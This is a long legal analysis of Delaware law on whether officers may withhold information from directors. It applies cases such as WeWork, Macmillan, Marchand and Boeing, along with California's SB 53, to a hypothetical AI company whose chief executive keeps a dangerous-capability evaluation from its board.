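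In *Henshaw v. American Cement Corporation* (1969), Duffy let Henshaw, a director, inspect the company's records, including those of the disputed transaction. A director can be hostile to management and still have a proper purpose. Duffy barred only the assistant and the law firm from the inspection, because their interests in the litigation were opposed to the company's. He refused to order Henshaw not to pass on what he learned, because Henshaw's duty as a director already covered that.

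Duffy's decision also helps a director who needs help interpreting a biology evaluation. He said a director "unquestionably" has a right to assistance and, within broad limits, may choose her own helpers, as long as they are qualified and have no interest adverse to the corporation. He was applying the common law, because section 220 then gave inspection rights only to stockholders. But a company that objects to an independent biologist would still have to explain what is wrong with that particular biologist.

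A Delaware company succeeded in refusing a director access to records in *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services, Inc.* (LeGrow 2016). Louis Bizzari, his estranged wife and David DiIenno were directors and equal owners of a waste-hauling business that Bizzari had founded. After he stopped working there in 2014, Bizzari demanded 25 categories of records, down to canceled checks and bank deposits. The company said he wanted the records so he could help his father's firm, a competitor.

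There was a good deal of evidence against Bizzari. He admitted helping his father's firm obtain the bonding, a form of financial guarantee, that it needed to bid for work. People had seen him at its premises and driving one of its vehicles. Two of Suburban Waste's employees testified in detail that he had tried to recruit them. LeGrow also found that he had hinted to employees or banks that the company was in financial trouble, in an industry where such rumors can lose a firm its credit. He was bitterly angry with the other two owners, which explained why he would damage a company he partly owned.

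LeGrow disbelieved much of Bizzari's trial testimony, including his denial that he had approached the employees. She also doubted that he would obey an order restricting how he used the records, and he had never offered to sign a confidentiality agreement. She concluded that he wanted the records either to hurt the company or to force a favorable settlement, and she refused his demand as a director. As a stockholder, he could still see, under a confidentiality order, financial statements, tax returns and a few other documents that he needed to value his share.

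LeGrow described the case as a rare exception, and the evidence in it was about what Bizzari had already done. Laster had made a similar distinction in the Morgans case, saying that "concrete evidence" of planned misuse, rather than a fear of it, might have changed the result.

Many directors who seek information have more than one motive, and a court may still grant them access. David found that Mellado had intended to pass information to the Florida agency investigating his company and, to a lesser degree, to help his other lawsuits, but that his main purpose was to do his job as a director. She did count his other motives against him when she decided how much he could see. Delaware decisions differ on whether a director's proper purpose must be the main one or whether any proper purpose is enough.

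An AI company would therefore need evidence about the director. It would have a serious case for refusing her access if she had been recruiting its researchers for a competitor or had leaked an earlier evaluation.

### Directors against directors at CBS

National Amusements, the holding company that Shari Redstone controlled, had about 80 percent of the votes at CBS but about 10 percent of the economic stake. Three of CBS's fourteen directors were affiliated with it. In 2016 and again in 2018, it pressed CBS to consider merging with Viacom, which it also controlled. Each time, the CBS board formed a special committee of independent directors.

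In May 2018 the second committee decided the merger would be bad for the other stockholders. It recommended issuing new voting shares, which would have cut the holding company's voting power to about 20 percent. The board approved the plan by eleven votes to three, and both sides ended up in court.

The holding company and the Redstones argued that the three affiliated directors were joint clients of CBS's lawyers and could see all of the lawyers' advice. The other side answered that the three had been adverse on questions of control "from the get-go", meaning since 2005, when CBS and Viacom split into separate companies.

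Bouchard would not accept a blanket claim of privilege in advance. He said he could not tell, for the eleven years before the first committee, when a conflict had arisen over any given issue or whether the affiliated directors should have known about it. CBS would have to claim privilege over particular documents, and the other side could then challenge those claims.

The affiliated directors could not have the committees' own communications with CBS's lawyers, and this question was easier to decide. The holding company had put itself on the other side of the negotiations by proposing the merger, and the board had openly told the three directors, by forming the committees, that it would deliberate without them.

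The excluded directors were still directors for every other purpose. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lessons Learned from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part VI* (2018) noted that the court had confirmed their right to company counsel's advice unless they were notified of their exclusion through proper procedures, and that the committees had excluded them only from committee matters. So a conflict over a merger would not stop a director from reading a safety evaluation.

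### Management against directors at WeWork

The excluded directors at Morgans and CBS were in dispute with other directors. At the office-rental company WeWork, management alone decided to withhold information, so the WeWork case is the closest Delaware authority on whether an AI company's chief executive can withhold findings from the board.

In October 2019, WeWork's board formed a special committee of two directors to consider a rescue by SoftBank, the Japanese investor. As part of the resulting deal, SoftBank offered to buy $3 billion of WeWork's stock. SoftBank abandoned the offer on April 1, 2020, and six days later the committee sued SoftBank in WeWork's name.

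SoftBank then wrote to the board, saying that the committee members had a personal interest in selling their shares and no authority to sue. The committee replied that every other director had a conflict of interest. By then, SoftBank had chosen four of the eight directors, including the chief executive.

The board told management to find two temporary directors, though the committee's two members voted against it. The new directors joined on May 29, formed a new committee and were paid $250,000 each for two months' service. They concluded that the original committee had no authority to sue, and management asked the court for permission to drop the case.

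The original committee suspected that the result had been fixed. It asked to see what management, the in-house lawyers and the law firm Skadden had said to one another about setting up the new committee, but not the advice that committee got from its own lawyers. Management refused, arguing that the two directors were adverse to the company and that management, caught between two factions of the board, needed legal advice that neither faction could read.

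Bouchard doubted that the two directors were adverse to WeWork, since their dispute seemed to be with SoftBank. He did not need to decide that question, because adversity is a ground on which a board or a committee may withhold advice, and WeWork's board had not decided to do so.

Neither side could find any authority on whether management alone may withhold a company's privileged information from a director. Bouchard held that it may not. Directors are presumptively entitled to such information as joint clients, and management cannot restrict that right "untethered from the oversight and ultimate authority of the corporation's board of directors".

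Management had warned that officers would be reluctant to consult lawyers if rival directors could read the advice. Bouchard said that the board's authority outweighed this concern. He added that management had undermined its own argument by conceding that the board could order it to disclose everything. He ordered WeWork to produce the communications and to make the chief executive, the chief legal officer and a Skadden lawyer available for questioning under oath. In December he refused to let WeWork drop the lawsuit, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board Committee’s Motion* (2020).

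### Whether the WeWork ruling covers an evaluation report

Bouchard ruled only on privileged information, and an evaluation report is usually not privileged. Part of his reasoning, that directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, does not apply to technical documents.

The rest of Bouchard's reasoning in WeWork depends on the board's authority over management under section 141(a), which applies equally to a test result. A chief executive who decides what the board may know about the company's main product is claiming the same superiority over the board that Bouchard rejected. The argument for access may be stronger for a test result, because WeWork's managers lost even though they relied on privilege, a long-established legal reason for secrecy.

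Management could reply that the Court of Chancery is a trial court and that the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree. WeWork's chief executive also owed his position to one side of the dispute, so Bouchard had reason to distrust his neutrality. A judge might have more sympathy for an executive who favors no faction and is sincerely worried about a biological weapon. But Bouchard stated his holding in general terms, and a director would find it hard to use a rule that depended on the executive's sincerity, because she would have to test his motives without seeing what he had withheld.

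A more careful chief executive would get the board's approval before refusing a director access. If the board had resolved that only named employees could read the most dangerous findings, he would not be acting unilaterally. This would answer the objection in WeWork but not the one in the Morgans dispute, where Laster refused to let a majority override an individual director's right to information. The resolution might bind the directors who had agreed to it. To refuse any other director, the company would still need one of the recognized grounds, unless a court accepted the danger of the findings as a new one. None of these judges had to consider that possibility.

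The same issue arises when the alleged ground for refusal is an improper purpose, because section 220(d) puts the burden of proof on "the corporation". In practice an officer or a lawyer often sends the refusal letter. But in Bizzari's case the other two directors were resisting him, and in Mellado's the letter came from a board committee. If a chief executive alleged an improper purpose while most of the board wanted the director to have the report, he would struggle to explain on whose behalf he was refusing.

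### Excluding one director without a committee

A board majority can probably withhold legal advice from an adverse director without forming a committee. Laster's wording allows "a board or a committee" to do it, and Jacobs gave a special committee only as an example of a proper procedure. *Directors’ Right to Access Privileged Communication* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) likewise reads the WeWork decision as leaving room for other board-level actions that demonstrate "manifest adversity". The safest course would be for the board to pass a resolution, at a meeting the director attends, that identifies the conflict and the subject on which it will take advice without her.

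If a director is not adverse to the company, a majority vote gives the board much less power to refuse that director access. The majority at Morgans had the votes to approve the deal but could not withhold the earlier advice about it from a fellow director. The two FairXchange directors who excluded Ira Weiss could not withhold advice from him either.

The law is less certain on whether a majority can use a committee to exclude a director who has no conflict. Laster listed the committee and adversity as separate limits, which suggests a committee might be enough by itself. But Kalisman and the affiliated CBS directors each had ties to a stockholder whose plans put it at odds with the rest of the board, so neither case raised the question.

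Suppose the majority in the AI example sided with the chief executive and openly gave the evaluation report to a committee of two directors. The committee could keep its own lawyers' advice confidential for as long as it needed to. That confidentiality is much less likely to cover the report, which staff wrote for the company before the committee existed. The excluded director could still demand the report under section 220(d).

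| Ground for refusal | Who can invoke it | What they must show | Must the director know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement made in advance (privileged material) | The company, under the contract | A contract from before the dispute that limits her access; how far it may go is unsettled | Presumably, since she or the investor who chose her must have agreed |
| Special committee (privileged material) | The board, by forming it, and then the committee | An openly formed committee under section 141(c), and advice that belongs to its work | Yes |
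| Sufficient adversity (privileged material) | The board or a committee, but not management alone | A conflict with the corporation on that subject, and the date from which she could not expect to share its advice | Yes, or she reasonably should have known |
| Improper purpose (records under section 220(d)) | The corporation, which must prove it in court | Evidence that her purpose is not reasonably related to her position, such as helping a competitor | No advance notice needed; the issue arises when the company refuses her demand |

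## What officers must tell the board without being asked

A director can demand a report only if she suspects it exists. If the outside director in the example had taken the chief executive's summary as good news, she would have depended on the officers to inform the board without being asked. Delaware law imposes a broad duty on officers to do so, but they seldom have to pay damages for breaching it.

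### An agent's duty to inform

Officers are agents of the corporation, meaning they act on its behalf and under its control. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Laster (2023) quoted the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. An agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal (here the corporation, acting through its board) any facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. The duty also covers facts the agent should know, so a chief executive can't avoid it by not reading an evaluation report.

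The Restatement qualifies the duty in two ways. First, the principal can change it, so a board may tell its officers what it wants to receive and in what form. Second, an agent need not pass on facts if doing so would violate "a superior duty owed by the agent to another person". A chief executive who had learned something under a binding promise of secrecy to a government might rely on this exception. One who is only worried about leaks would have to identify someone else to whom he owes a duty of secrecy, and explain why that duty outranks the one he owes the company.

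Delaware judges had recognized the duty before Laster did. In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), Leo Strine held that officers must pass on material information about the work entrusted to them to a superior or the board. An officer who fails to do this is liable only if he was disloyal or grossly negligent, and in Delaware corporate law gross negligence is close to recklessness.

A head of testing can probably do her duty by telling the chief executive, because reporting to someone more senior can be enough. Whether the directors find out then depends on him. A 2009 case about the insurer AIG suggests that telling the chief executive may not be enough if he is involved in the wrongdoing. Stockholders alleged that two senior officers had helped the chief executive inflate the company's value by billions of dollars. Vice Chancellor Strine inferred from the complaint that the two had known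 of misconduct they should have reported to the independent directors, and had hidden it "despite having a fiduciary duty to speak". Both men were also directors, so the case doesn't settle what an officer without a board seat must do.

### Silence in the Macmillan boardroom

In 1988 the publisher Macmillan was for sale, and its managers favored the buyout firm KKR. If KKR won, senior management would receive up to 20 percent of the new company. On September 26, the rival bidder, British publisher Robert Maxwell, offered $89 a share in cash, and KKR offered a package of cash and debt with a face value of $89.50. Macmillan's chief executive, Evans, called KKR and revealed Maxwell's price while another manager, Reilly, was in the room. KKR's representative realized the call was improper and ended it.

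The next day a financial adviser assured the board that both bidders had received identical information. Evans and Reilly knew this was false and said nothing. The board accepted KKR's improved bid and gave KKR an option to buy several Macmillan businesses, which would have effectively ended the auction.

In *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court called this silence "a fraud upon the board" and refused to let the option stand. It reasoned that directors who rely on officers' reports presume them to be accurate and complete. If people who stand to gain from a decision deceive the board, the decision loses the protection courts normally give business decisions. The court also blamed the outside directors, whom it described as "torpid, if not supine", for leaving the auction to managers with an obvious stake in the result.

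Evans and Reilly deceived the board without saying anything false at that meeting. The same reasoning could apply to a chief executive who stays silent while a colleague tells the directors that a model has passed review. But Evans and Reilly had a private interest in the outcome. A chief executive who hides a biological finding because he fears a leak may have none, so the harshest part of the ruling might not apply to him. His case would be much closer to Evans's if his bonus depended on the launch date.

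### When an omission is material

Officers can't tell the board everything, so they need to know which facts are material. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court said information is material if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making decisions with proper care.

John Haley, the chairman and chief executive of the professional services firm Towers Watson, led its merger talks with Willis, an insurance broker. Many investors thought the terms announced in June 2015 were bad for Towers. In September, ValueAct, an investment firm that owned about 10 percent of Willis, showed Haley a three-page proposal for his pay at the merged company. Stockholders later alleged that it would have raised his long-term stock awards from about $24 million over three years to more than $140 million. Haley then renegotiated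 the deal, and a special dividend for Towers stockholders rose from $4.87 to $10 a share. According to the complaint, he never told his board about the proposal. The head of the board's compensation committee testified that he would have wanted to know about it.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit because the board already knew that Haley would run a larger company and earn more, he had kept the board generally informed about the talks, and the proposal was not binding. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Valihura, writing for the majority, held that the proposal could have materially changed a conflict of interest that the board knew about only in general terms. Haley had to disclose the proposal even though it was not a firm offer.

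An AI company's management could similarly argue that the board already knows powerful models carry biological risks, that the directors get regular updates on testing, and that the result is preliminary. On Valihura's reasoning, none of these arguments would excuse failing to tell the board about a result that made the risk look much more serious than the directors had thought.

*CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* (Sherry, 2020) explains that one justice dissented, reasoning that the board already knew a raise was likely, so the details of the presentation added nothing material. Management's best argument would be similar. If the directors already know that a model has crossed the company's most serious risk threshold, one more experiment with the same result may not tell them much.

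Valihura assumed the allegations were true and did not find that Haley had put his own interests first. There is little other guidance. The law firm Morris James notes that courts have said less about what directors must disclose to one another than about what companies must disclose to stockholders.

The court applied a test for personal conflicts. The stockholders had to allege that Haley had a material interest in the deal, that he did not disclose it to the board, and that a reasonable director would have found it significant when evaluating the deal. A plaintiff who shows all three can overcome the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A finding about biological weapons isn't a personal interest, so this test often won't fit. The definition of materiality fits much better because it depends on what the directors need to know.

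Valihura also discussed *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), in which two directors of a subsidiary used its data to study how its parent company would benefit from buying out the other stockholders. They gave the study to the parent but not to their fellow directors, and the court found that they had violated their duty of candor.

### Reporting warnings upward

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company fired him in 2019. Stockholders alleged that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, while restaurant workers filed federal complaints and went on strike in ten cities. Fairhurst himself had pulled an employee onto his lap at a company party, in front of more than thirty colleagues. Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that officers have a duty of oversight, rejecting Fairhurst's argument that only directors do.

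His reasoning was partly practical. Boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while officers are there every day, and directors can't supervise a company unless the officers give them information. He also relied on a 2009 Delaware Supreme Court decision that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors.

Under this duty, an officer must make a good-faith effort to set up an information system for his own area, so that he learns what he needs to know and can report it. He also must not consciously ignore red flags, meaning signs that the corporation will suffer harm.

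The chief executive is responsible for the whole company, and most other officers for one part of it. At an AI company, the head of safety testing would have to report a finding of dangerous capabilities, and the head of sales normally would not. But Laster thought a sufficiently prominent red flag might oblige any officer to speak up. The law firm Akerman expects plaintiffs to struggle to win claims against officers over matters outside their responsibilities.

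Laster's definition of a red flag extends beyond lawbreaking and misconduct to information that is material to the officer's duties or that "a senior officer or the board would wish to have", which could include a dangerous-capability finding. Management might argue that such a finding is not a red flag, since most oversight cases concern lawbreaking or misconduct and a model's ability to help with a weapon is not in itself a violation.

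An officer who fixes a problem probably still has to report it. The better argument for management relies on a passage in which Laster says officers must "address or report upward" what they see. A chief executive who had added safeguards could say that he had addressed the problem and so had nothing to report. But Laster also describes an officer's job as identifying red flags, reporting them upward, and addressing those in his own area, which suggests that the officer must do both. An agent's separate duty to pass on material facts also continues after a fix, particularly if the board has to decide whether the fix is good enough for a release.

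A federal appeals court was less certain in *In re Tower Air* (2005) that officers had to tell the board about a danger. An airline's director of safety had told its officers about problems with aircraft maintenance, and they allegedly did nothing. The court let the claim against them proceed, observing that "Lives are on the line," but said in a footnote that it was "less sure" whether their failure to tell the directors was also a breach.

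To win an oversight claim, a plaintiff must prove that the officer acted in bad faith, and Laster held that carelessness, even gross negligence, is not enough. He found bad faith easy to infer in Fairhurst's case because Fairhurst was accused of the behavior he was supposed to prevent. A chief executive who withheld a finding because he sincerely feared a leak would have a much better defense, even though he acted deliberately. The company might have a stronger claim that he breached his duty as an agent to inform the board, because gross negligence can be enough to establish that breach.

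The claim belongs to the company, so the board usually decides whether to bring it. In a later order, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case against Fairhurst because the stockholders had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would have been futile. Directors who discover that an officer has kept something from them are probably more likely to fire him than to sue. But as Laster acknowledged, they may not discover it until the harm has been done.

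Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), criticized extending the oversight duty to officers as an "arguably unprecedented jump". Laster accepted that no earlier Delaware decision had expressly done so. Even if the Delaware Supreme Court sided with Bainbridge, officers would still have the older duty to inform their principal.

### Honest summaries and concealment

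Directors of an AI company don't want to read thousands of pages of test transcripts, and officers help them by condensing the material. As an agent, an officer only has to make a reasonable effort to inform the board, so one who leaves out something that later proves important has not necessarily breached his duty. He may have misjudged what mattered, or a subordinate may have misled him.

An honest summary omits detail but leaves the directors with an accurate idea of the risk. A memorandum that Fairhurst and two other McDonald's executives wrote for a board committee in June 2019 shows how a summary can do this. It came late, since workers had first filed complaints in 2016, but under the heading "What is occurring?" it described the workers' complaints and the allegation that harassment was systemic. Under another heading, it described the company's response, which included new training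 and outside advisers.

The phrase "passed review with added safeguards" describes the company's response but omits the finding. An officer could instead report that the model gave serious help with a biological weapon, that the safeguards stopped most but not all of the testers' attempts, and that one reviewer opposed the release. The officer could do this without naming the pathogen or repeating any of the model's answers. Most of what directors need to know to decide on a release can be reported this way, so an officer can usually protect the dangerous details without hiding the finding.

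Whether the officer discloses an omission also matters. If he tells the board that he has removed the technical appendix for security reasons, any director can ask to see it or object, which none of them can do if he says nothing. A court would probably also consider his reason for the omission. Shortening a paper because the meeting is short is ordinary management, but removing a reviewer's objection because it might delay the launch looks much more like what happened at Macmillan.

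### What the board must set up for itself

Directors can't just wait for officers to be candid, though Delaware law once seemed to let them. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen read that case narrowly and held that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for getting timely, accurate information to senior management and the board.

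The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways in which directors can be liable:

- They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so prevented themselves from learning about risks that needed their attention.

Both are hard to prove. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors in March 2023 because the stockholders criticized how the directors had responded to the warnings but did not plead facts showing bad faith. Directors who respond badly to warnings are generally not liable if they respond in good faith.

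In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder's suit against the company's directors to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no procedure that required management to report on it. Managers had received increasingly worrying test results before the deaths, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about the results. Management had given the directors some favorable information about food safety.

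The company answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The court found this insufficient because food safety was central to a company that made only food, and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

*In re Boeing* (2021) arose from two crashes of the 737 MAX, in which 346 people died. The Court of Chancery again found that the stockholders had adequately alleged a failure of oversight. No board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. Management sometimes mentioned safety in its reports to the directors, but at its own discretion, and internal safety complaints did not reach them. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

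A board that hears about dangerous capabilities only when the chief executive chooses to mention them is in much the same position as Boeing's board was. Such a board would do better to require a report on every major evaluation before release and to let the head of testing contact the directors without going through the chief executive.

The comparison is imperfect because food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulation, while Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk. A company might argue that a model's hazardous abilities are an ordinary business risk. This argument is weaker now that California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Both decisions also came at an early stage, when the court had to accept the stockholders' allegations as true.

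### Can directors agree not to be told?

Suppose the whole board, not just the chief executive, would rather not know about the most hazardous results. The directors may believe that they are likely targets for spies, or that knowing would do them no good. They pass a resolution that management should handle those results without reporting them to the board.

There are reasonable arguments that a board may excuse its officers from reporting dangerous-capability findings. Boards delegate most decisions, and Laster himself wrote that a board can tailor its officers' responsibilities. The Restatement lets a principal limit what its agent must report. Courts also give directors considerable freedom in designing an information system, once they have made some attempt to create one. A board that hears about every risk except one small category of technical findings has not "utterly failed" to set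 up a reporting system.

But the directors would give up information about the company's most serious risk. The second kind of liability in *Stone v. Ritter* covers directors who consciously disable themselves from being informed, and this resolution seems to do that in writing. Laster found it "unfathomable" that a board would approve an officer's plan to make no effort to report to it. A Delaware company's charter can shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Directors of a public benefit corporation would also risk losing the legal protection for their balancing decisions, which applies only if those decisions are informed.

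The outcome probably depends on what the directors have agreed not to be told. They can very likely decline to receive a pathogen's name or the steps of a procedure, which most of them couldn't evaluate. They can also have a committee read the full findings and tell the rest of the board how serious the risk is. An agreement that nobody on the board should learn that a dangerous finding exists would be much harder to defend. Neither *Marchand* nor *Boeing* involved an explicit agreement of this kind, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to cover one.

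Even a lawful resolution would bind the board only until the board rescinded it. It also would not necessarily take away an individual director's right to inspect records, because any advance agreement limiting her access must meet the conditions described earlier.

### Relying on what officers report

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, other employees, board committees and outside experts. The company must have chosen the experts with reasonable care, and the director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the experts' competence. A director with no training in biology can therefore rely on the head of testing without repeating the analysis.

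The outside director is generally still protected if the head of testing or the chief executive misleads her. Laster explained that when an officer fails in his oversight and the directors have no reason to know it, they may still have relied on him in good faith. They can then hold him to account without being liable themselves. In the example, the outside director who believed the chief executive's summary would probably be protected, but the chief executive would not.

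Once a director asks for the report and the chief executive refuses, she knows that it exists, that it concerns a biological weapon, and that he does not want her to read it. If she still votes for the release based on the same summary, she'll find it harder to say that she relied on it in good faith. She should object in writing, ask for the minutes to record her objection, and consider voting against the release until she has seen the report.

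The *Macmillan* court treated the directors' personal liability and the validity of their decision as separate questions. A director may owe no damages, but the decision she voted for can still be challenged because someone deceived the board. The court also held that directors could not use section 141(e) to avoid active oversight of something as important as the sale of the company. A company's first release of a model that can help with mass-casualty weapons may well be important enough to require the same oversight.

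### Board reporting in California's SB 53 and the EU code

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to report certain safety matters to their directors. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A Delaware corporation can qualify because the act is not limited to companies incorporated in California.

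A large frontier developer must have an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must share the reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing in a report, the company doesn't have to share that report with the accused officer or director.

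Under this rule, management cannot lawfully keep such a report from the board for more than about three months. In the example, any of the six employees with the full evaluation could probably use the channel if they thought the release was dangerous and safety risk was part of their job, but the directors might not learn of the report until after the launch. If all six were satisfied with the safeguards, there would be no employee report to share, and SB 53 does not generally require companies to give evaluation results to the board. The act does require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, but it does not require them to send their own directors scheduled reports on the subject.

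The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose general-purpose models pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose this risk. The code's signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI.

Signatories to the code promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. They must assign oversight of that risk either to the "management body in its supervisory function" (normally the board at a Delaware corporation) or to another suitable independent body. Someone must assure that body that the company's processes for assessing and reducing the risk are adequate. The code sets no schedule for this assurance and does not list findings that must reach the directors.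 A company could apparently meet this commitment by giving the oversight role to an independent council, in which case the code would not require the assurance to go to the board.

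## The hazard argument, premise by premise

When the outside director asked for the biological-weapon evaluation, the chief executive told her only that it was too dangerous to circulate. A careful lawyer could make a much better case for him, in five steps:

1. The finding could enable mass harm if it spread.
2. Each additional reader makes it more likely to spread.
3. Directors can decide well from a summary.
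4. There is no safer way of informing them.
5. The company's officers have the authority to make this judgment.

If all five claims are true, the officers may withhold the report and give the board a summary. The argument depends on all five, but some would do more damage to management's case than others if they were false. If the danger is confined to a few pages, management can still withhold those pages. But if the officers have no authority to decide, the chief executive loses even if he is right about everything else.

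### How much of the report is dangerous

To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, testers have to get it to try, and someone has to grade what it produces. A full report may therefore quote the model's best answers, including any errors it corrected in a tester's plan. Nobody can recall these instructions once strangers have copied them. When the worst outcome is thousands of deaths, even a small chance of a leak may justify expensive precautions.

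But an evaluation report normally consists mostly of a conclusion, a rating of how serious the risk is, a description of the testers' methods, the results of attempts to get past the safeguards, and any disagreement among the reviewers. The model's actual answers may be in an appendix. A thief who stole everything except that appendix would learn that the model was dangerous, but not how to make the weapon.

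Management can fairly reply that the report's conclusion carries some risk by itself, since Bostrom warned that the mere news that something is possible can attract people to it. The safeguard results may be worse. A list of the exact prompts that got past the safeguards contains no biology, but it would be very useful to someone who wanted to misuse the model after its release. The dangerous part is therefore larger than the appendix, but it isn't the whole report, because the testers can state how many of their attempts succeeded without printing the prompts.

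It is also odd for management to guard the report so closely while preparing to sell access to the model. If the safeguards reliably stop customers from getting the dangerous answers, management's position is consistent, because the report contains information the product won't give them. If they don't, the public will soon be able to get from the product what the directors may not read. The directors need to know which is true before they vote on the release, and they would find that out from the report.

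### How much risk each reader adds

Thirteen people seem clearly more likely to leak a secret than six, but how much more likely depends on assumptions that management would have to defend.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 1 percent chance per year of letting the report leak, whether through carelessness, theft or intent. The chance that all six employees keep it safe for a year is 0.99^6, or about 94.1 percent, which leaves a 5.9 percent chance of at least one leak. If seven directors also read the report, the chance of at least one leak among the thirteen readers rises to 12.2 percent. With *n* readers who each have a probability *p* of letting it leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

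Management could fairly say that informing the board has doubled the risk, but that result depends heavily on who reads the report and how.

| Readers | Yearly chance of a leak per reader | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Six employees | 1% | 5.9% |
| Six employees and the director who asked | 1% | 6.8% |
| Six employees and seven directors | 1% | 12.2% |
| Six employees and seven directors with copies in personal email | 1% for employees, 3% for directors | 23.9% |
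| Six employees and seven directors who read in a secure room | 1% for employees, 0.1% for directors | 6.5% |

On these numbers, the way directors read the report affects the risk more than the number of directors who read it, since seven directors reading in a secure room add less risk than one director with her own copy.

The calculation also assumes that each reader's chance of leaking the report is independent of the others'. This is often false. If everyone reads the report on the same company server, one break-in exposes it no matter how many people have permission to open it. If that were the only risk, giving seven directors access to the same server would add no risk. The simple formula overstates the effect of adding readers when they share a cause of failure like this.

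Management might answer that directors are worse risks than employees because they have other jobs, they travel, and their names are public, so a spy knows whom to target. Those are good reasons to assume a risk of 3 percent instead of 1 percent for a director who reads the findings at home, but they are also good reasons not to let her read them there.

The formula counts only what can go wrong when more people read the report, but more readers may also notice a mistake. If each of the seven directors had even a 5 percent chance of spotting a serious problem that the six employees had missed, the chance that at least one would spot it would be about 30 percent. The same caution about independence applies, since directors who hear the same briefing tend to overlook the same things. Still, a manager's calculation is incomplete if it includes the chance of a leak but leaves out the chance of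 stopping a bad launch.

### Which decisions a summary can support

Boards routinely work from summaries, and the law protects directors who rely on them in good faith. Few directors could follow a virology protocol, and one who tried might understand less than if she had read a clear one-page summary by the head of testing. Management is right that a summary is enough for many decisions.

What the summary has to contain depends on the decision.

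| Decision | What the directors need to know |
|---|---|
| Pay for better security around the test results | The conclusion |
| Tell a government agency about the finding | The conclusion and how serious the risk is |
| Accept a claim that a new safeguard fixes the problem | The method: who attacked the safeguard, for how long, and with what access to the model |
| Delay the release for more tests | The uncertainty: what the testers still don't know, and how long it would take to find out |
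| Release the model | All of the above, and whether anyone who saw the evidence objected |
| Keep relying on the officer in charge of testing | The dissent, and enough of the report to check the summary against it |

The method matters because the same conclusion can rest on very different evidence. "No tester got past the safeguards" means little if two people tried for an afternoon, and much more if twenty specialists tried for a month. Dissent matters for a similar reason: a rating of "moderate risk" might mean that all the reviewers thought the risk was moderate, or it might be a compromise between one who saw no problem and one who thought the release indefensible.

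None of these decisions requires the name of the pathogen or the steps for making it. Directors could therefore make nearly all of them well from a good summary, as the argument claims. But the sentence the board actually received, "passed review with added safeguards", would not support any of them.

The last decision, whether to trust management, is the exception. A director can't tell whether an officer's summaries are reliable by reading another of his summaries. She needs the report itself, or someone she trusts who has read it. This is the weakest point in management's case for summaries, because this decision is one of the few that a board can't delegate to management.

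### Safer ways of informing directors

Even if the full report is dangerous and each copy adds risk, the chief executive has to show that every safer way of informing the directors would fail, and there are at least four such ways.

Under supervised reading, the director reads the report in a room at the company's offices, without a phone, and leaves her notes behind. This prevents the most likely kinds of leak, such as a stolen laptop or a forwarded email, although she can still remember and repeat what she read. It also takes some of her time and makes it harder to consult anyone. Showing her the report only on a locked screen may not be enough, because section 224 of the Delaware Code requires a corporation to convert electronic records into legible paper form if a person entitled to inspect them asks. The section does not require the company to let the paper leave the room.

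The company can black out the pathogen's name, the procedures, and the prompts that defeated the safeguards before giving the findings to the board. The main difficulty is deciding who makes the redactions. An officer who wants the launch to go ahead might remove a reviewer's objection along with the hazardous details, and the director couldn't tell. The company can reduce this problem by labeling each redaction with the kind of material removed and having a second person, preferably one who opposed the release, confirm the labels.

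An independent biologist who reports to the board can read everything, question the testers, and tell the directors whether the summary is fair. This adds one reader instead of seven. Section 141(e) lets the directors rely on a carefully chosen expert. It would be safest for the board to choose the expert, since one whom the chief executive picked and can dismiss is not much of a check on him. The expert can tell the directors how strong the evidence is, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

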